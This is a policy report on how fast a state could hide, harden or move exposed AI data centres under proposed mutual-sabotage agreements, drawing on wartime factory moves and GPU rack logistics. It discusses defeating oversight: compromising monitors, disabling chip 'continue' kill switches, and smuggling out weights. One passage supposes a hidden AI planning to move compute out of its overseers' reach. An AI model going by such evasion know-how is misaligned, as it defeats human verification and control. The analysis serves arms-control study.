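# Breakout Time: How Fast a State Could Hide, Harden or Disperse Exposed AI Compute

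## What an agreement to stay exposed is, and what breakout time measures

A mutual exposure agreement is a deal in which two rival states each keep their large AI data centres where the other can see and disable them. If one side starts a project the other finds intolerable, such as a rush to build an AI system far more capable than any human, the other can stop it. Since both know this, neither has much reason to start. No such agreement exists, but two proposals, from 2025 and 2026, describe how one might work. Both proposals depend on a state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to get its AI programme out of its rival's reach, and on whether the rival could notice and act sooner than that.

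### Why large AI sites are exposed

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of machine learning quickly by performing many operations at once. Newer chips do several times the work of older ones, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines it as processing performance expressed in units of one Nvidia H100, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses it to compare companies' computing power. The 2025 forecast projected that the world's stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents.

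Developers use these chips to train models. A model starts as billions of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. During training, the chips run text or images through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. Chips that share the job have to keep exchanging their adjustments, so developers pack them close together and connect them with very fast links. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model without training it again. A state trying to save its AI programme from attack therefore has to protect both the chips, which are heavy, hot and hard to replace, and the weights, which fit on a handful of storage drives.

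Packing the chips together makes the sites conspicuous. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, held about $7 billion of hardware and needed some 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the growth trend up to that date continued, the leading site in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Such sites have substations and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats these images as a check that does not rely on what companies publish, and suggests them as one of several tools for monitoring a future agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it, so an inspector would have a short list of places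 to visit.

The same sites are easy to put out of action. A data centre stops when it loses power or cooling, and its owner can't move it out of danger. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* bases the military argument on AI infrastructure being expensive, exposed and slow to replace. The exposure is a by-product of engineering and cost. Companies built large sites because they were cheaper and better for training, and built them above ground because no one was attacking them. An agreement would make staying exposed an obligation.

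### MAIM: deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches its missiles first because the other could still retaliate. The threat in MAIM is smaller and comes earlier. A state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

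A rival's options escalate, starting with spying to find out what the project is and where. Insiders or hackers can then quietly degrade the training so that the model comes out worse than it should. If that fails, the rival can openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then physically strike the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty, because sabotage is so much easier than defence.

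A state could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) judge this slow and very costly, and a buried site would still depend on outside power and on staff whom a rival could recruit. They also suggest that states could reach "formal understandings" not to fortify. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that each stayed open to the other's retaliation. This idea leads to a mutual exposure agreement, in which both sides deliberately keep a weakness because removing it would frighten the other into acting. Whether the threat of sabotage would work is disputed, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* groups the objections under three claims that the argument needs.

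### MACD: building the off-switch in advance

MAIM applies to the world's data centres as they already are. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario subtitled *Plan A*, the two powers design theirs so that they can be destroyed. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, which calls it a recommendation, "not a prediction". The group puts the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview about the scenario.

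In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to prevent an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, lists the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through the customer records of the firms that design and make them. Then they move the chips they find into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. The group estimates that this would catch 98.5% of existing chips. That figure comes from a model because nobody has tried such a census.

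While the deal lasts, research on better methods slows but both countries keep building data centres, which creates a new danger. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates how much this growth would speed up an intelligence explosion. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would otherwise take a year would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and perhaps a single day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). If the deal collapsed with all those chips still running, everyone would be worse off than if the two countries had never signed it.

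Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD) is the safeguard against that. Each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. Kokotajlo described two ways of doing it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and recommended using both.

One way is for chipmakers to design American chips so that they need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips so that they need one from the United States. Forethought calls these codes encrypted "continue" messages. A government can shut down the other side's chips by no longer sending the messages. A chip that needs a message every day would run for at most a day after the last one, while a chip that needs one every month could run for weeks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) recounts an earlier American version of the idea, proposed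 in 2024 by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, for a chip with an "operating license" that would not run without authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against people determined to get round them, and few would be more determined than a government defending its own AI programme.

The other way relies on geography, and Kokotajlo offers it for those who suspect that someone will hack the codes. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States, though he says any willing host would do. If the deal breaks down, each side can seize the other's data centres near its border. He expects the staff to wreck their own chips before the enemy arrives, so the owner would lose them either way. Using third countries is meant to keep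 the fighting small. Occupying a compound in Mongolia might not start a world war, whereas Chinese missile strikes on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, easily could.

An agreement that exposes both sides equally can still leave them very unequal if it fails. Under MACD, according to Forethought, each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", outside the arrangement, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so mutual destruction would not leave either with nothing. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's working computing power and China has 20%, but their shares of the chips in cold storage are 80% and 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's computing power from more than half of the American total to about a tenth.

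### Where the clock starts and where it stops

The term breakout time comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. It can change a lot even if the state's intentions don't. Iran's fell from about a year under the 2015 nuclear deal to a few weeks after the deal collapsed. The measure doesn't include the extra time needed to build a usable weapon, such as a bomb that fits on a missile. Analysts accept this omission because the uranium is the hardest part to make and inspectors can weigh it.

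For AI, breakout time is the time from a state's first forbidden step until its AI programme can survive the rival's response and still reach its goal. Every part of that definition is harder to measure than a quantity of uranium, and the start and end points can both change.

A state that means to hide chips in a mountain has to dig or find a tunnel, bring in power and cooling, move the chips and switch them on. Breakout time could be measured from the earliest preparation, the first act that breaks the agreement, or the first act that a satellite could see, and these may be years apart. The advantage of measuring from the first violation is that negotiators can move the starting point by changing what the agreement bans. If it bans large power connections to tunnels, breakout begins when the cable goes in. If it bans only the removal of chips from declared sites, the state can legally finish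 its tunnel, and breakout begins when the first lorry takes chips away. The rival may well have watched the whole construction by then, but it would have had no violation to act on.

It is harder to define when breakout time ends. If it ends when enough chips are out of reach, breakout time in Plan A is zero, because the 1.5% of chips that the census misses are already hidden on the day of signature. If it ends when the state has a decisive capability, meaning an AI system good enough to overpower the rival, the answer is very different. Alexander reports the group's calculation that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach that point. Because the result depends so heavily on the endpoint, the definition requires both survival and a goal within reach.

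A third possible end is a finished training run, which can come early. A state might move no hardware and race to finish training on its exposed machines, copying the weights to a safe place as it goes. Once the copies are out, destroying the data centre no longer destroys the model, though the state will still need chips to run it. For a state doing this in the scenario's 2033, breakout time could be about two weeks, so inspectors who visited once a month might miss the breakout entirely. Kokotajlo makes much the same point when he argues for publishing the activity logs of research data centres in real time, because a cheating company that has just had a monthly visit knows it has a month until the next one.

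Whether a capability is decisive also depends on what everybody else has. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed destroying the world's chip factories instead of guarding ever more data centres. A defender of Plan A replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips confers little advantage while the open projects have vastly more, but could confer a great deal in a world that had stopped making chips. The proposer answered that Plan A has its own weakness, because a small hidden project that built a smarter AI could use it to plan how to move a few percent of the huge legal clusters out of bombing range, and then run the AI on those. The hidden chips would only need to make that move possible, not win by themselves. Both arguments were only sketches, but an estimate of breakout time that looks at one hidden site in isolation will probably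 miss how much the site's value depends on the chips elsewhere.

### The timing test

On the rival's side there are two intervals. Detection time runs from the first forbidden step until the rival has evidence it is willing to act on, which can be much later than the first suspicious photograph. Response time runs from that evidence until the action takes effect, and it includes the time that leaders spend deciding. An agreement can hold if

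detection time + response time < breakout time.

The right-hand side is also the rival's response window, since anything the rival does later no longer matters. Forethought's critique divides the problem for MACD in nearly the same way, into detecting a violation, destroying the computing power and deciding to do so. It gives the most weight to the decision.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the test. On day 0 a state starts to install power and cooling in an old tunnel, which the agreement forbids. On day 60 lorries begin to carry chips there from a declared site. By day 100 enough chips to finish the project would be running underground, beyond the reach of any weapon the rival has. The rival spots the new transformers and is sure of what they are by day 30. Its leaders argue for 25 days, and its forces need 15 more to prepare and carry out a strike. The strike therefore takes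 effect on day 70, 30 days before the chips would be running.

Small changes undo this.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Detection, days | Response, days | Breakout, days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement forbids the tunnel work | 30 | 40 | 100 | Holds by 30 |
| Agreement forbids only moving chips | 10 | 40 | 40 | Fails by 10 |
| State needs only a finished model, ready on day 60, and smuggles out the weights | 30 | 40 | 60 | Fails by 10 |
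| Leaders argue for 65 days instead of 25 | 30 | 80 | 100 | Fails by 10 |
| Agreement forbids only moving chips, but the rival can cut off "continue" messages within a day | 10 | 26 | 40 | Holds by 4 |

The second row has the same tunnel and the same schedule as the first. The rival detects the violation faster, because lorries full of chips are easier to recognise than transformers, but it still acts too late because its detection and response could not start until day 60. The last row shows the intended benefit of MACD. Cutting off the messages replaces 15 days of military preparation with one day of waiting. This saves the agreement if nobody has tampered with the chips, although the 25 days of argument remain.

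A rival can be fast enough on average and still often be too late. Suppose that in the first case the rival needs 30 days to detect the work half the time and 80 days the other half. Its total averages 95 days, which is under the 100 available, but each actual total is either 70 or 120 days. The state therefore finishes before the rival can act half the time, and a government that badly wants to win might accept those odds. Passing the test also shows only that the rival could act in time, and it may still decide that acting isn't worth it.

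### Four ways out, in the open or in secret

A state has four main ways to take its AI programme out of a rival's reach. It can move chips from declared sites to places the rival doesn't know about or can't strike. It can harden the programme, mainly by putting it underground. It can disperse the work over so many sites that the rival can't find or disable enough of them. Or it can copy the model weights to another location and leave the original buildings exposed. In practice these methods overlap, because chips have to be moved into an underground site and copied weights need chips to run on.

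Any of them can happen openly or in secret, and the test works differently in each case. In an open breakout, the state stops pretending to comply, so detection time falls almost to zero. The outcome then depends on whether the state can finish before its rival decides and acts. Forethought imagines a defector that quietly disables the shutdown mechanism in the chips, then flies in troops to guard its data centres abroad. If the rival delays for days, it could be too late to stop the breakout.

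In a secret breakout, which nuclear analysts call "sneak-out", the state moves chips a few at a time and keeps its power use modest. This lengthens breakout time, but the state hopes it will lengthen detection time more. Kokotajlo's team worked through one such case, a Chinese project that runs on smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric station. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, and in the team's model it progresses too slowly to overtake the open projects for years. Kokotajlo also argues, whatever the exact figures, that anyone who believes such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years should believe that the giant exposed data centres could do it in a few months. By this argument, people who fear hidden sites should worry even more about the visible ones.

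A competent cheat would probably combine secret and open breakout. In the sequence Forethought describes, the cheat first compromises the monitoring equipment, then starts the forbidden research on the exposed machines and continuously copies out the weights and new methods. It also prepares to defend those machines and destroy the rival's as soon as the secret is out. The breakout is secret until someone notices and open after that, and by then much of what the rival wanted to stop may already be elsewhere.

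## How fast states moved and buried their factories, 1941 to 1945

No state has yet tried to move an AI programme out of a rival's reach, so the closest thing to a measured breakout time comes from the Second World War. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved much of its arms industry east, out of the path of the German army. Germany later split its aircraft works among hundreds of small sites to protect them from British and American bombing, and moved its rocket works, and later much else, underground. Much of the evidence on Germany comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), for which American investigators inspected factories, questioned managers and collected records that officials had hidden.

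### The Soviet evacuation

The Soviet government had prepared almost nothing when Germany invaded. Stalin had rejected a Moscow official's prewar plan to evacuate a million people from the city, and the Communist Party set up its evacuation council only on 24 June 1941, two days after the invasion, according to Wikipedia's *Evacuation in the Soviet Union*. The first wave of evacuations ran from late June to the end of December, and a second followed in the summer and autumn of 1942. Over the two years the authorities moved 1,523 large defence enterprises, according to *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History.

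*Railways during the war*, by Russian Railways, gives higher figures of about 2,500 factories and 18 million people, moved in more than 1.5 million wagons. The larger count presumably includes smaller plants. The wagon total averages about 600 per factory, but people filled many of the wagons, so the average for machinery must have been lower. The trains also had to share the track with the army. Moscow was both the hub of the rail network and one of the industrial centres most at risk, as Fassbender points out in *The Transfer of Soviet Factories During World War II*, and its defence alone took more than 333,000 wagons of military freight.

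The council decided which factories would go and to which cities. Workers dismantled the machines, or at least the crucial ones, and loaded them onto trains, while demolition crews destroyed the rest. At the destination, officials either fitted the machines into an existing factory or opened a new site, which might also need roads, water and electricity. Some crews installed machines outdoors before the factory had walls, as a photograph in the Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* shows.

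How long a plant stood idle is much harder to establish. The Evening Post's *Soviet Industry* (1941), a New Zealand newspaper report from that October, describes a Leningrad factory that workers dismantled in August and had running "in full swing" three weeks later. It adds that a thousand others had moved just as successfully. This is wartime press from a month when Moscow had reason to sound confident, and the figure of a thousand is too unreliable to use. Three weeks is at least possible for the Leningrad factory, because it joined a small local plant that was already working. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how quickly a factory could restart on an empty site.

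The amount of output lost is no clearer. About 100 aircraft plants moved, yet Soviet aircraft production rose from 10,500 in 1940 to 15,000 in 1941, according to VVS Air War's *The evacuation of the Soviet aviation industry in 1941* (2016). But almost six months of 1941 came before the invasion, and factories that worked at full capacity until they moved could have raised the year's total even if output collapsed in the autumn. Only monthly figures for each plant would show the loss. The evacuation is better evidence about scale, because it shows that a state with no ready plan but a working railway could move a large part of its arms industry in two campaigns, the first lasting six months.

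### Germany spreads its aircraft plants

Germany had more warning and made little use of it. In 1942 the Air Ministry finished a study on dispersing the whole aircraft industry. The plan met resistance from the High Command, because it looked defensive, and from manufacturers, because small plants are inefficient. Focke-Wulf, a fighter manufacturer, had by then decided to move from Bremen to four towns farther east, but the government did not order the whole industry to disperse until February 1944, after several days of heavy raids deep inside the country.

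The industry then moved quickly, spreading 27 aircraft plants over 329 sites in March and April 1944, according to *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (Gilbert, 1946), an account by a member of the Survey's staff. Engine makers took longer, spreading 51 plants over 249 sites between April and August. The neglected plan of 1942 helped, as did emergency powers that let officials commandeer buildings, give the machinery priority on the railways and order workers to go with it. Aircraft bodies were also fairly easy to divide up, because workers built wings and tails in bolted steel frames that they could move to another town, whereas an engine works depended on sets of precision machine tools.

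Dispersal disrupted production, even though fighter output rose by 30 per cent in March and had trebled by September. The Bombing Survey traces the rise to production programmes from August and October 1943, which had already filled the factories with parts and half-built aircraft. Germany had also entered the war with about twice the aircraft plant it needed, most of it working a single shift. Managers could therefore run two shifts before a move, build up a stock of parts and use it while the machines were in transit.

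The investigators estimated that bombing prevented Germany from building about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it built 53,000. They attributed roughly half of the lost production to wrecked factories and half, some 9,000 aircraft, to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. These are modelled figures, based on subtracting actual production from planned production. The investigators said they believed the plans partly because of the opinion of the German official who chaired the main aircraft committee. They also thought that Germany would have lost at least as much production if it had not dispersed its factories.

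Much of the inefficiency was permanent. The same official estimated that dispersed plants needed 20 per cent more workers, counting the people who moved, inspected and chased up parts. There weren't enough experienced managers or inspectors for hundreds of sites. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained that landing-gear wheels from different plants didn't always match.

Dependence on railways did the most damage. Some manufacturers now made parts several hundred miles apart, so they could not assemble an aircraft until several trains had delivered them. It was nearly impossible to stop production at the small plants by bombing them, and their output grew well into 1944. When Allied bombing broke the transport system that winter, the parts stopped arriving and aircraft production collapsed.

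Dispersal hid much of Germany's aircraft production from Allied intelligence. The official Allied estimate was that Germany built 22,440 aircraft in 1944, while German records show 39,807. The best-hidden plants were Messerschmitt's forest factories, which were clusters of narrow, green-roofed wooden buildings under a closed canopy of trees. Photo interpreters noticed that the Germans were using a motorway as a runway, and fighters destroyed many of the jets parked beside it, but nobody found the factories. According to figures Messerschmitt gave the investigators, its forest plant at Gauting cost 700,000 marks and took two months to build, as planned. Its underground plant at Kematen cost 4.1 million marks and was still unfinished after ten months, with 2,500 of the planned 4,200 square metres of working space. The underground plant cost about 13 times as much per square metre of working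 space.

### From Peenemünde to Mittelwerk

The German army developed the V-2 ballistic missile at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. British bombers attacked the site on the night of 17 August 1943, according to Brückler's 2017 thesis on forced labour in the arms industry, *Zwangsarbeit von KZ-Häftlingen in der Rüstungsindustrie*. The High Command then gave the rocket programme tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany.

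Those tunnels saved most of the digging. A private company had begun them in 1936, and the government had been storing fuel in them, so they needed only minor changes. Crews started installing tools and power systems in September. Mittelwerk, the company set up to run the works, produced its first rockets in January or February 1944, and the plant was ready for full-time production in August, a year after the raid.

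Output rose slowly for reasons that had little to do with the tunnels. Early in 1944 about 80 per cent of the V-2s the Germans fired burst in the air before reaching their targets. Engineers took three months to fix the fault, and in June Hitler ordered production cut until they had finished. Mittelwerk's director estimated that the plant made 250 rockets in August and 850 in December, though the armaments ministry's figure for December was 618. Shortages of sheet metal and fuel probably limited output after that, and then the railways failed.

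The works were close to bomb-proof, with 43 to 61 metres of rock overhead and railway tracks inside so that workers could load trains unseen. But their supplies were vulnerable. The electricity came from two stations about 16 kilometres away, and a single factory at Jenbach, in Austria, made the rocket's pumps and turbines. The Bombing Survey thought that destroying the power stations would have stopped production for a while, but Allied bombers never bombed them, and Allied intelligence never discovered how much depended on Jenbach.

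Concentration camp prisoners did most of the construction, according to *Whatever it takes*, a memorial exhibition by Gedenkstätte Porta. They also did much of the assembly. On the V-weapon lines, 6,000 slave labourers worked alongside some 3,100 Germans, and the SS held about 20,000 people in a camp at the tunnel entrance. About 20,000 people died in Mittelbau-Dora, the camp system around Nordhausen, by historians' estimates, compared with about 2,700 killed by the V-2s that landed in the London area.

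### The wider move underground

Few other projects began with such suitable tunnels. In March 1944 the government set up the Fighter Staff, a crisis team of officials, company representatives and SS officers, to keep aircraft production going. It first planned to convert existing caves and tunnels quickly, and soon added new galleries and half-buried bunkers to its plans, according to Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *The Jägerstab*. It gave the 20 largest projects to the SS, which controlled the prisoners.

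Shepherd's *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica* describes two projects inside one hill at Porta Westfalica, in north-western Germany, that turned out very differently. Builders began work in the lower of two old sandstone quarries in mid-March 1944 and had 5,000 square metres ready on schedule on 30 May, about 11 weeks later. An aircraft-parts company had nearly finished installing its machines there by the end of July, but in August the authorities gave the space to an oil company instead. The upper quarry was for a Philips radio-valve factory, which the Germans brought from Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, including its inspection benches. Builders finished the space in September, but the factory produced valves for only a few weeks, in February and March 1945. The plan was to make 12,000 valves a day, but the factory made only about 7,000 working valves in all, because dust got into many of the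 others and prisoners sabotaged some.

Daimler-Benz was ordered in the spring of 1944 to move into a gypsum mine at Neckarelz, near Heidelberg, and its machine shop was underground by late summer. The shop still had no independent power supply, its goods lift wasn't ready until the start of 1945, and damp harmed the machine tools. Production at the main plant it supplied recovered to only 70 per cent of its earlier rate. In March 1945 bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and also damaged the power cables, the main waterworks and the access road, but the mine wasn't seriously harmed. The managers concluded that without its own power and water an underground plant was "a hopeless undertaking".

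BMW fared worse still. In March 1944 it decided to move its engine works from Munich to a railway tunnel in Alsace, and it completed the move in September, just as the Allied armies approached. It then had to move everything back, which took until November. The company lost several thousand engines to the two moves, more than it had lost to earlier bombing.

The plans called for nearly three million square metres of underground or partly underground space, to be completed by 1946, according to a conference paper by Shepherd (2010). Three of the bigger sites in use at the end of the war were Nordhausen, Neckarelz and Bergkristall, a tunnel complex in Austria that Perz (2023) identifies as the largest underground plant Messerschmitt brought into operation. Together they had a little over 200,000 square metres, about 7 per cent of the planned total. Smaller sites would raise that share, but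 it is hard to say by how much. The giant concrete bunkers added no usable space. Gilbert counts eleven planned and five started, while Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *Underground relocations and workplaces* counts six planned, the most advanced of which was 70 per cent complete when work stopped in 1945.

### What set the pace

| Move | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad factory to a working local plant | Dismantling to renewed output | 3 weeks (press claim) |
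| 27 German aircraft plants to 329 sites | Main period of moving | About 2 months |
| Forest factory at Gauting | Construction | 2 months |
| Lower quarry at Porta Westfalica | Start of work to first 5,000 m² | 11 weeks |
| V-2 production to Nordhausen | Raid on Peenemünde to first rockets | 5–6 months |
| V-2 production to Nordhausen | Raid on Peenemünde to full-time production | 12 months |
| Philips valve factory at Porta Westfalica | Start of work to first valves | 11 months |
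| Tunnels at Bergkristall | Start of digging to just over 50,000 m² | 13 months |

Most of these times come from official records or from managers whom investigators questioned soon afterwards. The Bergkristall figure is less reliable because it comes from a battlefield-history site, *Airplane factory Bergkristall*. The site also reports that the SS used more than 10,000 slave labourers to dig the tunnels.

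Existing space saved the most time. A state could have machines in an existing building, quarry or tunnel within two or three months. Making new space took about a year, even with thousands of prisoners whom the SS was willing to work to death. Setting up production took several more months. At Nordhausen, six months passed between the first rockets and full-time production, and the valve factory needed five months after the builders had finished. Power, lifts, ventilation, tooling and an unfinished design all delayed production after the digging was done.

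The political delay was longer than any of this. Germany had a dispersal plan in 1942 but did not order its use until early 1944, and then carried out most of the airframe move in two months. Measured from the plan, the dispersal took nearly two years. If an agreement let a state draw up such plans and reserve the buildings, a rival would have only the last two months to react.

### Machine tools and AI chips

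AI chips weigh far less for their value than wartime factory equipment, so a modern state would not need 1.5 million railway wagons to move them. Transport would probably take up a smaller share of the total time, though how fast crews can remove and reinstall racks is a separate matter. The two countries' experience is still useful for judging what happens at the destination, where chips are at a disadvantage compared with wartime factories.

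The plan for the lower quarry at Porta Westfalica called for an electricity supply of 2,500 kilovolt-amperes, or at most 2.5 megawatts, for 11,000 square metres of factory. xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, or about 120 times as much. Cooling a data centre would also be a new problem. Engineers at Porta Westfalica installed coke-fired boilers to keep one of the tunnels warm, and cooled its air with a water spray in hot weather. German underground plants had constant trouble with power and air at loads that would be tiny for a large data centre, so a time like 11 weeks for a converted quarry is better read as a minimum for preparing the space than as an estimate for a working AI site.

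German industry could also add a second shift and build up stocks before a move. AI chips in heavy use already run day and night, so any time in transit is lost computing time. Germany's machines also usually survived the bombing. By September 1944 its aircraft engine plants had lost only about 5 per cent of their machine tools to bombs, and workers could dig out the rest and move them somewhere safer. The electrical equipment attached to the tools suffered most, especially from fire, and an AI server consists entirely of electrical equipment. A state with AI chips would therefore probably have to move them before the first strike, whereas Germany could wait for the first raids and then move what was left.

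War sped up these moves in some ways and slowed them in others. Governments could seize buildings and workers, and Germany used the labour of prisoners whose deaths its leaders were prepared to accept. But the work was also hindered by bombed railways, shortages of steel and cement, and, in BMW's case, an approaching army. A state at peace would have fewer powers but far better conditions, and it isn't obvious which difference would matter more.

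Secrecy is a clearer difference. The Soviet Union and Germany had to hide where their factories went, but they didn't have to hide that they were moving them, because their enemies were already attacking. Under a mutual exposure agreement, the move itself could be the violation, so the wartime timelines fit an open breakout much better than a secret one.

The forest factories are the most encouraging precedent for a state that hopes to hide its compute, but probably also the most misleading. Trees and green paint were enough to hide them because the work inside was mostly joining wings, noses and tails, which takes little power. A large data centre under the same trees would need a large power supply and a way to get rid of its heat.

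## Moving the chips: dismantling, transport and modular data centres

A state could move a very large AI cluster in a few dozen lorries. Most of the delay would come at the destination, where the chips need cooling and as much electricity as about 80,000 households use.

### What there is to move

The example here is a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, when it was the largest AI site in the world in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. By June 2026, the neighbouring Colossus 2 had eleven times as much computing power as the example cluster.

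Current AI chips come in racks, steel cabinets a little taller than a person. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips on 18 flat trays, plus nine trays of switches that let the chips work as one machine. Lenovo lists its version at 135 kilowatts for a full rack, with peaks of 155. Each chip equals about two and a half H100s in computing power, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 110,000 chips of this generation as 278,000 H100-equivalents. One rack therefore holds about 182 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 550 racks.

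TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the weight of the very similar GB200 rack as 1.36 tonnes, while *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, by the installation company Introl, allows 1.5 tonnes. The cluster's 550 racks would therefore weigh 750 to 825 tonnes. At ten racks per lorry, a cautious figure that leaves room for crates and padding, 55 lorries could carry everything except the network switches, cables and pumps. The racks would cover only about 350 square metres of floor, excluding aisles.

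Electricity is a bigger problem. The racks alone are rated at 74 megawatts, and Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, which include other computing equipment, imply 86 to 90 megawatts for the same computing power. Pumps and chillers would bring the total to roughly 100. Other chips need more. The first 100,000 H100s at Memphis took 139 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, or 210 megawatts per 100,000. A Chinese programme using Huawei chips would need more than twice as much power at its new site as one using Nvidia's latest.

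### From one hall to another

Operators first save the state of whatever is running, stop the jobs and cut the power. Then they drain the coolant. Liquid carries away about 90 per cent of a GB300 rack's heat, flowing past the chips and through hoses connected to pumps outside the rack. Lenovo ships its racks with pressurised nitrogen in the pipes, and they can then tolerate temperatures down to −40°C, whereas a rack with water still in it has to stay above 5°C. A crew in a hurry might skip the draining in summer and accept some leaks, but in a northern Chinese winter the pipes could freeze and burst.

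Next, workers unplug each rack, roll it out, crate it and load it. Introl counts over 5,000 connections in a GB200 rack. Most are internal and can stay in place during the move, but 288 optical cables link each rack to the network, so crews would have to reconnect about 158,000 cables in all, each to the right port. The new site also needs a strong floor, because a loaded rack puts nearly 1.9 tonnes on each square metre, almost twice the rating Introl gives for a standard raised floor. A factory with a thick concrete slab would therefore suit better than an office building.

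After placing the racks, crews connect power, coolant and network, check for leaks and run test jobs. Lenovo specifies a coolant flow of 59 litres a minute for each rack if the coolant arrives at 25°C and 177 litres if it arrives at 45°C, or between 32,000 and 97,000 litres a minute for the cluster.

Some parts will fail, but we can only guess how many. For machines that are not being moved, Lenovo advises customers who want next-day repairs to keep spare trays equal to 2 per cent of their order, or about 200 for the 9,900 chip trays in this cluster. If the journey broke one tray in twenty, the crews would have about 500 broken trays and would need to run a slightly smaller cluster until they could repair them.

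| Step | Time | Basis | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare power, cooling and floor | None if ready, otherwise about 3 months or more | Company statements and satellite images | Can finish before any chip moves |
| Save work and shut down | Less than a day | Guess | One hall at a time while others run |
| Disconnect and drain | 2–6 hours a rack | Guess | Many crews at once |
| Remove, crate and load | 1–3 hours a rack | Guess | While other crews drain the next racks |
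| Drive 1,000 km | 1–2 days | Calculated | With every other step |
| Place and connect 550 racks | 13–55 days | Fast end inferred from real sites, slow end guessed | With dismantling and driving |
| Test and replace failed parts | About a week after the last rack | Guess | Begins with the first racks |

These steps can overlap, with one crew draining the last hall while another tests racks that left in the first convoy. If the destination is ready, the whole move takes about as long as the slowest step, probably placing and connecting the racks, plus a few days for the first lorries to arrive and a week of testing at the end.

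A state could also leave the racks behind and take only the trays. Lenovo notes that workers can slide the trays out without draining the coolant, because the connectors seal themselves. Each chip tray weighs 29 kilograms, so the 9,900 trays would weigh 287 tonnes and fill 15 to 30 lorries, depending on the packing. This would make leaving much quicker, but the state could use the trays on arrival only if it had matching empty racks waiting at the new site.

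### How quickly crews can install racks

The most famous figure comes from Colossus 1, where NVIDIA (2024) announced that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to Epoch AI, 25,000 chips were online on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. xAI may well have started training on part of the cluster while crews were still installing the rest, so the 19 days probably don't cover the installation of all 100,000 chips.

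Those two dates imply about 3,400 chips a day. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI's count rose by 220,000 chips between satellite images of 6 April and 15 June 2026, or about 3,100 chips (44 racks) a day. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both are rough. Epoch AI infers the dates from cooling equipment, drone pictures and company disclosures, and some of the racks that came online by June may have been in the building in April. xAI was also installing new racks straight from the factory. Disconnecting used racks, driving them across a country and reinstalling them would surely take longer.

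| Racks installed per day | Lorries per day | Days to install 550 racks | Total days, destination ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (xAI's best pace) | 4–5 | 13 | 23 |
| 20 | 2 | 28 | 38 |
| 10 | 1 | 55 | 65 |
| 2 (a slow, secret move) | 1 every 5 days | 275 | 285 |

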